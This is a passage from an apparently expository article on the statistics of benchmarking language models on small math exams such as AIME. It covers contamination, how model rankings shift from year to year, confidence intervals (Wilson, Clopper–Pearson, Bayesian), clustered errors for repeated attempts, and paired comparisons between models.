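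An exam's mix of topics can have a large effect on some models' scores. *MathArena* (2025), the first paper about the testing platform of that name, sorted the problems of four 2025 competitions by subject. The models averaged 65% on number theory and 39% on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. Replacing three number theory questions on an exam with three combinatorics questions would lower the average score by about 2.5 points. OpenAI's o3 would lose only 0.9 points, because it did well on both subjects. The smaller model s1.1-32B would lose 4 points, because it scored 60% on number theory and 20% on combinatorics.

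If one year's exam lowers all scores equally, the ranking doesn't change, but a change of topics can reorder the models even when students find the exam no harder than the last one.

### Models that changed places

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested 33 small models on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, averaging ten runs on each exam. From 2024 to 2025, scores fell for 30 models, stayed the same for two and rose only for S1.1-7B. The average drop across all 33 was 7.2 points. Several pairs of models also swapped places. The table shows a small swap and a large one.

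| Models compared | Gap in 2024 | Gap in 2025 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 minus Open-RS3 | 31.3 − 29.7 = +1.6 | 22.7 − 24.7 = −2.0 | 3.6 points |
| LIMR minus S1.1-7B | 30.7 − 19.0 = +11.7 | 7.8 − 21.0 = −13.2 | 24.9 points |

Random variation between runs could by itself explain the Open-RS swap. The two models' scores on single runs had standard deviations between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Even after averaging ten runs, this variation alone gives the change in the gap between the models a standard error of 3.9 points, which is more than the observed change of 3.6 points.

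The change between LIMR and S1.1-7B is much larger. To see whether chance could produce it, we need the standard error of a difference between two differences:

1. The question noise of each score can be estimated from its average and its variation between runs, as for the models in the previous section. For LIMR it is 7.8 points in 2024 and 3.6 in 2025. For S1.1-7B it is 6.4 and 5.0.
2. Part of this cancels within each year. If the two models' chances of solving each question have a correlation of 0.5, the question noise in the gap is 7.2 points in 2024 and 4.5 in 2025.
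3. Attempt noise in the four averages adds another 2.5 points.
4. The standard error of the change is √(7.2² + 4.5² + 2.5²) = 8.8 points.

The change of 24.9 points is therefore about 2.8 standard errors. That figure depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has published for these two models. With a correlation of 0, the change would be 2.1 standard errors, and with a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 4.

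For two models chosen in advance, chance would produce a change of at least 2.8 standard errors about once in 200 comparisons. But someone picked this pair after looking through the whole table of results. The 33 models form 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 pairs, so two or three pairs should show a change that large by chance alone.

Hochlehnert and colleagues think their results show overfitting, meaning that some training methods raised scores on AIME 2024 without making the models much better at new problems. They suspect reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the correct ones. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, seemed to carry over better to new problems. The next table gives each trained model's gain over its starting model.

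| Model | Training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning | +16.4 | +15.7 |
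| S1.1-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| Bespoke Stratos | Supervised fine-tuning | +8.0 | +10.7 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The pattern fits their explanation, except for DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero, but the individual results are weaker evidence than they appear. LIMR's gain shrank the most in the table, by 10.9 points, which is only 1.3 standard errors by the method used above. A model probably resembles its own starting point more than LIMR resembles S1.1-7B, and a correlation of 0.8 would make the change 1.9 standard errors. FastCuRL's gain shrank by 2.9 points, about the change that attempt noise alone would typically produce.

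LIMR and Oat-Zero 7B both began from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which fell from 20.7% to 8.7% without their added reinforcement learning. More than half of LIMR's 22.9-point fall therefore did not come from that training.

### A ranking that differed in three years

The ranking of several training methods changed across three exam years in a small study by an independent researcher, *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026). Deng trained Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning. In some versions, each training problem came with a draft solution written by a smaller model. The draft could be right or wrong, and could be for the same problem ("matched") or a different one ("mismatched"). Deng then tested every version without drafts, using 4,096 attempts at each question.

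| Drafts used in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Wrong, matched | 8.6% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| Correct, mismatched | 9.6% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Wrong, mismatched | 8.9% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

Training with correct drafts from other problems ranked first in 2024 and 2025 but last in 2026. The scores differ because each year's exam has different questions. Random variation between attempts cannot explain the change, because averaging over so many attempts reduces that variation to less than a tenth of a point. Even the largest gap within a year, 1.4 points in 2026, is worth less than half a question.

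Deng's main claim uses pass@1024, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. The version trained with wrong, mismatched drafts led on the 2025 and 2026 exams, with 72.6% and 71.7%. On the 2024 exam it scored 68.3%, behind the version trained without drafts at 73.0%. Deng suspects that one of the original models was trained on the 2024 questions, but has not verified this.

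Pass@1024 is a poor measure for an exam like the AIME. There are only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per question would get about 64% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). Deng also checked the reasoning in 239 correct answers and found that 96.7% reached the right number by invalid steps. The accuracy figures in the table are a safer basis for comparing the versions. By accuracy, the order also changes between the 2025 and 2026 exams. The original models were trained before both exams, so contamination isn't needed to explain a change of order.

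### Chance, harder questions or contamination?

A model's score may fall on a newer exam because of chance, because the questions are harder, or because the older score was too high. Contamination can inflate the older score if exam questions or close copies were in the training data, or if developers used the exam to tune the model. In that case, the newer exam gives a more realistic result.

Chance could explain why nearly every model's score fell in the results of Hochlehnert and colleagues. All 33 models answered the same 60 questions and many share a starting model, so their scores tend to fall together. Their average fall of 7.2 points is about as large as the typical difference between a single unchanged model's scores in two years.

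Harder questions should lower students' scores too, whereas contamination affects only models that have seen the old exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues call AIME 2025 more challenging than AIME 2024, but the student average rose from 37.8% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2025. If the students were equally able in both years, the 2025 exam was slightly easier for them.

*MathArena* uses students' results more systematically, comparing models' scores in the two years with those of students at the same percentile. If students at a certain percentile scored 50% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, a model that scored 55% in 2025 should have scored about 50% in 2024. A much higher 2024 score suggests contamination. Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than students' results would predict. The excess was nearly 60% for QwQ-Preview-32B, which *MathArena* calls extreme contamination. The excess was much smaller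 on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

This comparison adjusts for a harder or easier year, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that students at a given percentile are equally good in both years. Student averages rose every year from 2023 to 2026, and better preparation or cheating could explain some of the rise. The MAA cited the integrity of the competition when it announced stricter arrangements for 2027. If preparation or cheating raised students' scores in 2025, the exam was harder than it appears, and the method would exaggerate contamination in the models.

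The second assumption, that a change in difficulty affects models and students alike, may not hold, as the results by subject show. The comparison also doesn't remove the chance variation in each model's score that comes from which questions were asked. If the 10% to 20% are percentage points, they are 1.3 to 2.7 times the 7.5-point standard deviation for two equally hard exams. Chance could explain the lower end for any one model, but not the result for QwQ-Preview-32B.

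Shortly after students took the 2025 AIME I, the blog Lemmata (2025) found that MathArena's scores for its 15 questions were in line with those on the 2024 exam, which eased some of the blog's concerns about contamination. But if the 2025 exam was a little easier, similar raw scores mean that the 2024 scores were somewhat too high. Fifteen questions were also too few to settle the matter, because the difference between a 15-question and a 30-question score has a standard deviation of about 9 points from question noise, enough to hide a 10-point boost from contamination.

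Some well-known models scored about the same or higher on the 2025 exam. OpenAI has reported both 9% and 12% for GPT-4o on AIME 2024, and *MathArena* reports 11.7% on AIME 2025. OpenAI's o1 rose from 74% to 81.7%. These comparisons are rough because different testers produced the two years' scores, possibly with different model versions and settings.

Scores fall much further when researchers compare the 2025 exam with all earlier ones. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested nine models on 933 questions from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 questions from 2025. All nine did worse on the 2025 questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fell from 40% to 1%. If its true accuracy on the new questions had still been 40%, the standard error of a single run would be 8.9 points. The 39-point fall is more than four times that, so chance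 is not a credible explanation. The researchers averaged five runs, which makes chance even less credible.

The remaining possible explanations are contamination and difficulty. The older questions had been public for up to four decades, so they had many chances to enter Llama's training data. They also come from more than 40 years of exams, whose average difficulty may differ from that of one recent exam. A comparison with the 2023 and 2024 exams alone would be more informative, although even these were public before the researchers ran their tests.

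*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations by looking at how a model reaches its answers. The model, whose training data ended in July 2024, scored 58.5% on questions from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. It often failed to finish its reasoning. It finished on 62% of the older questions and got 90% of those right. On the 2025 exam, it finished 11 of 30 questions and got all 11 right. The study concludes that the new questions were harder or less familiar, and that the model had not relied on memorised answers.

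The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence also fits contamination. A model that has seen a problem or its solution in training may reach the answer sooner, and so finish more often. On the old questions, 6.6% of the model's unfinished attempts were still right, which the study attributes to partial memorisation. These answers contributed only about 2.5 points to the 58.5%.

Grades for written proofs show a similar fall. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared three models' work on competition problems from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Average grades on the newer problems were 14% lower for o3, 21% lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 37% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear how much of this is due to contamination, because the newer problems may also be harder. Gemini had the latest cutoff, January 2025,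 so only 29 problems counted as new for it.

### What release dates can rule out

Release dates offer the most direct protection against contamination, because a model cannot have trained on questions that did not yet exist. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of a training method for reasoning, warns that AIME 2024 may overlap with the public collections of competition problems it used for training, so a gain on that exam would be hard to interpret. The study also tested on AIME 2026, which took place well over a year after the release of the Qwen model it started from. Training raised accuracy on that exam from 5.3% to 17.8%, and memorised questions are an unlikely explanation for the gain.

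A leaderboard can compare a model that could not have seen an exam's questions in training with one that could have. AIME 2025, for example, was held after Qwen2.5 was released but before the Qwen3 models of summer 2025. Some of the newer models' lead on that exam may therefore come from contamination, and that advantage can disappear on the next exam even if the models haven't changed.

New exams can contain some old material too. The MathArena team searched the web and found, on math discussion sites, problems similar to eight of the 30 on AIME 2025. Most of the eight were easier, and the team judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

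Researchers can also test for memorisation without comparing exam years, by giving a model the beginning of a question and checking whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examined how often such tests raise false alarms, using the 60 questions of AIME 2025 and 2026 as controls. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is older than both exams, yet one version of the test flagged four of the 60 questions (6.7%). A stricter version that required an exact match flagged none of them, but it flagged 8.8% of the MATH-500 questions for the same model. Short endings are easier to guess, so the tests flagged 31.5% of the MATH-500 questions with at most eight words left to complete, compared with 5.5% of those with 25 or more.

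A flag shows that a model may have memorized the wording of a question, but the model might have solved the question anyway. To estimate the effect on the score, researchers still have to compare the model's results on old questions with its results on new ones of similar difficulty.

### Do different exams agree on the ranking?

Despite these problems, *MathArena* argues that results from a single competition are generally robust. Its evidence is the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Among three 2025 competitions, the AIME, HMMT and the Stanford Math Tournament (SMT), every correlation was above 0.97. Agreement with a fourth, the Brown University Math Olympiad (BRUMO), was weaker, with a low of 0.82 for HMMT.

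These correlations are good evidence that one exam can separate strong models from weak ones. The 15 models tested on all four competitions had average scores from 51% to 88%, a gap too wide for chance to plausibly put the weakest ahead of the strongest. But the top three models' average scores were within 1.4 points of each other, and their order changed from one competition to the next.

| Model | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | SMT | Average |
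|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 89.2% | 77.5% | 95.8% | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| o4-mini (high) | 91.7% | 82.5% | 86.7% | 88.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 84.9% | 86.2% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 5 points lower than o4-mini on HMMT and ranked last of the three models. On BRUMO, it scored 9 points higher than o4-mini, and MathArena's own significance test placed it alone in first, so someone who saw only those results would have called it the clear winner.

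A high correlation can hide such changes because it depends mostly on models that are far apart. The usual formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Suppose two exams rank 15 models identically except that the top three are in reverse order. The first and third models each move two places, so the sum of *d*² is 4 + 4 = 8. The correlation is 1 − 48 / 3,360 = 0.986, which is higher than the 0.97 that MathArena reports as a sign of close agreement. Even if every model but the last swapped places with a neighbour, the correlation would be 0.975.

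The spread of ability has the same effect on an ordinary correlation between scores. The 15 models' averages have a standard deviation of 13.3 points, so a correlation of 0.97 would correspond to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points in each model's score relative to the others. The top three averages have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Among models that close, the same noise would reduce the correlation to about 0.1, so their order on one exam would be almost no help in predicting their order on the next.

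All four competitions also took place in 2025, so the correlations do not directly measure agreement between years. Hochlehnert and colleagues report results for 33 models in both years, and the Spearman correlation between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 works out at 0.90. The six best models finished in the same order both times, while LIMR dropped from 10th place to 25th. The 2024 scores ranged from 0% to 53%, and a range that wide produces a high correlation even when some models in the middle change rank considerably.

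The best models of 2026 have much closer scores. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists many models' scores on one set of 30 AIME questions. At least seven got 29 right, and at least five more got 28. With one more mistake, a model tied for first would drop to seventh or lower.

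## Which error bars hold with only thirty questions?

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of a score. If a model gets all 30 AIME questions right, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This rules out any true accuracy below 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 21% of such exams.

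Just below a perfect score, the interval extends too high rather than being too short. For 27 right answers out of 30, it runs from 79% to an impossible 101%, and the intervals for 28 and 29 also pass 100%. Dekoninck and colleagues publish an interval of 91.7% to 101.3% for MathArena's best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, which is consistent with 55 right answers out of 57.

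The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results varies around its true value in a bell curve, even if each result is simply right or wrong. Thirty results are not always enough for this to hold. A bell curve is symmetrical, whereas a very strong model's score can fall well below its true accuracy but hardly rise above it. The formula also calculates the standard error from the measured score, so a lucky score near 100% makes the error bar too short.

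### How often does the usual interval miss?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated exam results from 100 known true accuracies, drawn evenly from the range 0 to 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four exam lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They then calculated intervals by several methods and measured the share of each method's intervals that contained the true accuracy. This share, called coverage, should be 95% for a 95% interval. With 100 questions, the usual interval's coverage was only 92.5%.

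They plot the coverage for 30 questions without giving a number, but we can calculate it. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all 31 possible scores from 0 to 30. Scores of 0 and 30 therefore make up 2/31 of the cases, or 6.5%, and their zero-width intervals always miss the true accuracy. Intervals for the other 29 scores miss it in another 6.1% of all cases. The coverage is 87.5%, so the interval misses one time in eight instead of one in twenty. With 10 questions, the same calculation gives 77% coverage.

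These figures are averages over weak and strong models, and the usual interval is less reliable for the strongest. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets a perfect score on 55% of 30-question exams, so the interval misses the true accuracy more than half the time.

Redrawing the questions by bootstrapping does not solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues redrew each simulated exam 10,000 times, and coverage was still well below target on small exams. If a model got everything right, every redrawn exam also has a perfect score, and the interval again has no width. If it missed one question out of 30, the bootstrap interval runs from 90% to 100%. That excludes a true accuracy of 85%, which would not be surprising after such a result. More redraws would not fix this, because they all come from the same 30 answers, only one of which is wrong.

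### Three better intervals

The statistician E. B. Wilson proposed a better method in 1927. Instead of calculating one standard error from the measured score *s*, it considers every possible true accuracy *p* and uses the standard error that *p* would imply. The interval contains each *p* that lies within *z* = 1.96 of its own standard errors from the score:

(*s* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

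Solving this for *p* gives

centre = (*s* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 24 right answers out of 30, the centre of the interval is (0.8 + 0.064) / 1.128 = 76.6%. The half-width is 1.96 / 1.128 × √(0.00533 + 0.00107) = 13.9 points, so the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. It is almost as wide as the usual interval of 66% to 94% but is lower, because a high score is more likely to include some good luck than bad.

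For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to *n* / (*n* + *z*²) = 30 / 33.84 = 88.6%. If the true accuracy were 88.6%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and a score of 100% would be exactly 1.96 standard errors above the true accuracy.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would do at least as well as the observed score on only 2.5% of exams. Its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would do no better than the observed score on only 2.5% of exams. For a perfect score, the lower limit solves *p*³⁰ = 0.025, which gives 88.4%. For *k* right answers out of *n*, software can read both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

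lower limit = 2.5% point of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

The third method, which is Bayesian, starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the exam, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally likely, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). The 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Unlike an ordinary 95% confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior.

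| Method | 24 right out of 30 | 30 right out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 65.7% to 94.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 62.7% to 90.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4% to 92.3% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 62.5% to 90.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy, but as a result it is usually wider than necessary. On a 30-question exam the three methods differ by at most about two points, so the choice between them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula. For the model with a true accuracy of 98%, Wilson's interval contains the true value 98% of the time.

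### Does the prior decide the answer?

With a uniform prior, the posterior mean equals the score after adding one right and one wrong answer to the exam. A perfect 30 out of 30 therefore gives a posterior mean of 31/32, or 96.9%.

The main simulation favours the Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, so its average coverage had to be right. They therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, but still used the uniform prior to calculate the intervals. The Bayesian intervals became too wide, but this effect faded quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual method.

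A tester who already knows something about a model could use a narrower prior and get a shorter interval. But a strong prior can easily outweigh 30 questions. Suppose the tester expects an accuracy of about 83% and uses a Beta(100, 20) prior, which counts for as much as 120 questions, or four years of the AIME. After a perfect score, the posterior is Beta(130, 20), with an average of 87%, which is below the lower limits in the table. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because it lets the exam results determine the error bar.

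### Is the usual formula good enough?

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem and considers bootstrapping unnecessary for most large tests. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual method works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use, no worse on large tests and much better on small ones. They chose not to name a minimum number of questions, because the number needed depends on the circumstances and is hard to know in advance.

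The calculations support using Wilson's interval for exams like the AIME, though how much the choice matters depends on the score. For 15 right answers out of 30, the usual interval is 32% to 68% and Wilson's is 33% to 67%, so either works. With 800 right answers out of 1,000, the two agree to within about 0.1 percentage points. The usual formula fails when scores on a small exam are close to 0 or 100%, and leading models now score close to 100% on the AIME.

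### Questions that belong together

All the intervals so far treat each answer as independent. Some tests break this assumption by asking several questions about the same text. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of those questions wrong, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for such tests, allows for this. It first adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group, then squares the totals. For *N* answers in all, it is approximately

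clustered standard error = (1/*N*) × √(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²)

If a group's answers tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations have the same sign, so the square of their sum is large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 texts, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which sets the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

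This method also gives intervals that are too short when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups and found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave the right coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping did. It assumes that an AI model's accuracy on each group comes from Beta(*dp*, *d*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the AI model's overall accuracy and a small *d* means that accuracy varies widely between groups. Similarly, when two simulated AI models answered the same questions, the non-Bayesian methods all had coverage far below target on small exams, while a Bayesian model that accounted for the pairing did well.

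Clustering cannot estimate how much scores vary between exam years either. If we treat the 30 questions from one year as a single cluster, their deviations from their mean add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero.

### Four attempts are not four questions

Repeated attempts at a question also form a group. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 30 questions. It solves 20 questions every time, four questions three times and two questions twice, and it never solves the other four. That makes 96 right answers out of 120, or 80%.

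Treating all 120 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120) = 3.7 points. The total deviations within questions are 0.8, −0.2, −1.2 and −3.2, so the clustered standard error is

√(20 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² + 2 × 1.2² + 4 × 3.2²) / 120 = √56.8 / 120 = 6.3 points

A single run with the same score would have a standard error of 7.3 points. The extra 90 answers therefore reduced the error by only one point, but counting them as 90 extra questions would make it look as if the error had halved.

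The same issue arises with different wordings of a question. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put each of 30 questions to a model in six wordings. To estimate the uncertainty, Kaplan redrew whole questions with all their wordings rather than treating the 180 prompts as independent. A tester who bootstraps repeated runs must decide whether to redraw questions, attempts or both. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a blog post by engineers at the job site Indeed, compares several of these strategies. In two of its simulation results, a strategy failed because its interval was for a quantity other than the accuracy the engineers wanted to estimate.

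The first version of *MathArena*, from May 2025, counts attempts as questions. It describes the number in its formula as the number of questions, but its intervals fit the number of attempts. OpenAI's o3 averaged 87.6% ± 2.7 points on four competitions with 143 questions, and each question had four attempts. With 572 independent answers, the formula gives

1.96 × √(0.876 × 0.124 / 572) = 2.7 points

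With 143, it gives 5.4 points.

For new questions of the same kind, the right error bar lies between ±2.7 and ±5.4 points. The smaller figure would be correct only if the model found every question equally hard, and the larger only if its four attempts at a question always gave the same result. Under Wang's rule of thumb that question noise and attempt noise each make up half the variance of a single run, the error bar is 5.4 × √(1/2 + 1/8) = 4.3 points.

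The published ±2.7 is too wide for the original 143 questions, because only attempt noise matters for those, and by the same rule it amounts to ±1.9 points. The published interval is still too narrow for new questions.

*MathArena* also checked its method by generating 100 answers per question for several models and computing 25 scores for each model, each based on four answers per question. Each model's scores were close together, which the paper cites as support for averaging four runs. But every score came from the same questions, so the check measured only the variation between attempts.

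A later version of the paper adds GPT-5 and uses the same calculation for its score of 55% ± 10.9 points on 20 programming problems from the website Project Euler. That error bar fits 80 independent attempts; 20 would give ±21.8 points. In the 2026 paper on the platform, Dekoninck and colleagues state that the formula uses the number of attempts and treats them as independent. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 91.5% on the September edition of ArXivMath has an error bar of ±5.3 points, which fits two attempts at each of 53 questions. Counting only the questions would give ±7.5 points, and Wang's rule gives about ±6.5.

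For the overall leaderboard, Dekoninck and colleagues use simulation instead. They fit an item response model, which estimates question difficulty and AI models' ability together, and use it to generate 1,000 new sets of results. This gives GPT-6.1 Sol's overall score of 80.6% an interval of 78.2% to 83.0%. The simulations reuse the same questions, so this interval also leaves out question noise.

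When a score is near 100%, even the clustered standard error is unreliable. If a model gets all four attempts right on all 30 questions, the standard error is zero. Wilson's formula gives a lower limit of 96.9% if *n* is the 120 attempts and 88.6% if *n* is the 30 questions. Using the average score and the number of questions is the cautious choice, though it somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it ignores the extra precision from repeated attempts. For Gemini's 98.13% at the top of Vals AI's leaderboard, based on 60 questions, this method gives an interval of 90.8% to 99.6%.

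The Bayesian model for grouped questions could give a more precise answer if each question is treated as a group. Wang's distribution of question difficulties is the case where *d* = 1, which is also the average of *d* in Bowyer and colleagues' prior.

### A Bayesian interval for the same thirty questions

A Bayesian method does not automatically include question noise. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian replacement for pass@*k*, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They give every question its own uniform prior. If the model solves a question *c* times in *K* attempts, the estimated chance of success on that question is

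*m* = (*c* + 1) / (*K* + 2)

The model's score is the average of *m* over the *n* questions. The standard deviation that describes its uncertainty is

σ = (1/*n*) × √(sum of *m*(1 − *m*) / (*K* + 3))

This prior is much stronger than the one Bowyer and colleagues use, because it adds a right and a wrong answer to every question instead of to the whole exam. After a single perfect run, the estimate for every question is 2/3, so the model scores 67%. After 80 perfect runs, it scores 98.8%. When every model makes the same number of attempts, the prior shifts all scores by the same rule, and Hariri and colleagues prove that the ranking is then always identical to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. They also show how to convert σ into an error bar for the ordinary average.

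They tested the method on AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025, with 80 attempts per question. They compared rankings from fewer attempts with the ranking after all 80, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. After ten attempts, the average τ was above 0.90 on all four exams. Rankings by pass@*k* took longer to settle. That is a good reason to prefer accuracy to pass@*k*, but it is not evidence for the Bayesian estimate over accuracy, since the two give the same ranking.

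Intervals add to a ranking by showing which models the data cannot separate. On AIME 2025, a ranking of 11 models did not reliably settle within 80 attempts. When Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 models on that exam and let neighbours share a place if the data could not separate them, only 11 distinct places remained. They also simulated two models answering 30 questions, with accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. It took about 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model, to be 95% confident which was better.

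That confidence applies only to those 30 questions. Hariri and colleagues define the true score as the average a model would reach with unlimited attempts at the given questions, so σ shrinks towards zero as the attempts increase. If a model averages 60% over 80 attempts at each AIME question, Wang's rule gives an interval of about ±1.4 points from attempt noise alone and about ±12.5 points when question noise is included.

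Their own rankings show the difference. The table gives the places of two models among the 20, with the shared places in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BRUMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (medium) | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 3 (2) | 12 (7) |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 8 (4) | 9 (5) | 7 (5) | 3 (2) |

The intervals separate the two models, with gpt-oss-20b ahead on the first three exams and OpenThinker2-32B ahead on BRUMO. With 80 attempts per question, random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain such a large change. The intervals on the first three exams did not indicate that the order could reverse.

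## How should two models be compared on the same questions?

Suppose model A gets 24 of 30 AIME questions right (80%) and model B gets 20 (67%), with one attempt at each question. By the usual formula, the 95% interval is 66% to 94% for A and 50% to 84% for B. The difference between the scores could be due to chance, but the overlap between the intervals is a poor reason for thinking so, although many readers would rely on it.

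The confidence intervals for two scores can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though a test of the difference has a p-value of 0.03. If two such intervals do not overlap, however, the p-value is below 0.05.

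The error bars of A and B separate only if the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their half-lengths, which is 1.96 × (7.3 + 8.6) = 31 points. That standard is too strict, because two independent scores are rarely both far off in opposite directions. Their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is √(7.3² + 8.6²) = 11.3 points, and a gap of 1.96 × 11.3 = 22 points is enough.

Shorter bars would bring the overlap rule closer to a proper test. In simulations reported in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of overlapping intervals, 84% intervals came closest to matching a test at the 5% level. But that result applies to independent samples. When both models answered the same questions, a gap of less than 22 points is usually enough to show a significant difference.

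### Removing the difficulty the models share

A paired comparison uses the two models' results question by question. For A and B, suppose the 30 questions divide as follows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| A wrong | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A hard question tends to lower both scores, so it has less effect on the gap between them. To see how much this helps, let *A* and *B* be the two models' results on one question, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let *a* and *b* be their averages. The variance of the difference is the average of ((*A* − *a*) − (*B* − *b*))². Multiplying out the square gives

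(*A* − *a*)² + (*B* − *b*)² − 2(*A* − *a*)(*B* − *b*)

The averages of the first two terms are the models' own variances. The average of (*A* − *a*)(*B* − *b*) is called the covariance, and it is positive if the models tend to do well on the same questions. So

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

In the example, Var(*A*) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 and Var(*B*) is 0.667 × 0.333 = 0.222. The covariance is the share of questions that both models solved, minus the share we would expect if their results were unrelated: 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.067. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.160 + 0.222 − 0.133 = 0.249. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance and uses 0.382.

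Dividing the gap by its standard error gives *z*, and a *z* above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | *z* | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | √(0.382 / 30) = 11.3 points | 13.3 / 11.3 = 1.18 | −9 to +35 points |
| Paired | √(0.249 / 29) = 9.3 points | 13.3 / 9.3 = 1.44 | −5 to +31 points |

Miller's paired formula divides by 29 instead of 30, a small correction that some testers also apply to single scores. With the same correction, the unpaired *z* would be 1.16. Pairing makes the comparison more precise without requiring more answers from either model, but A's lead is still not significant.

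### This year's exam against last year's

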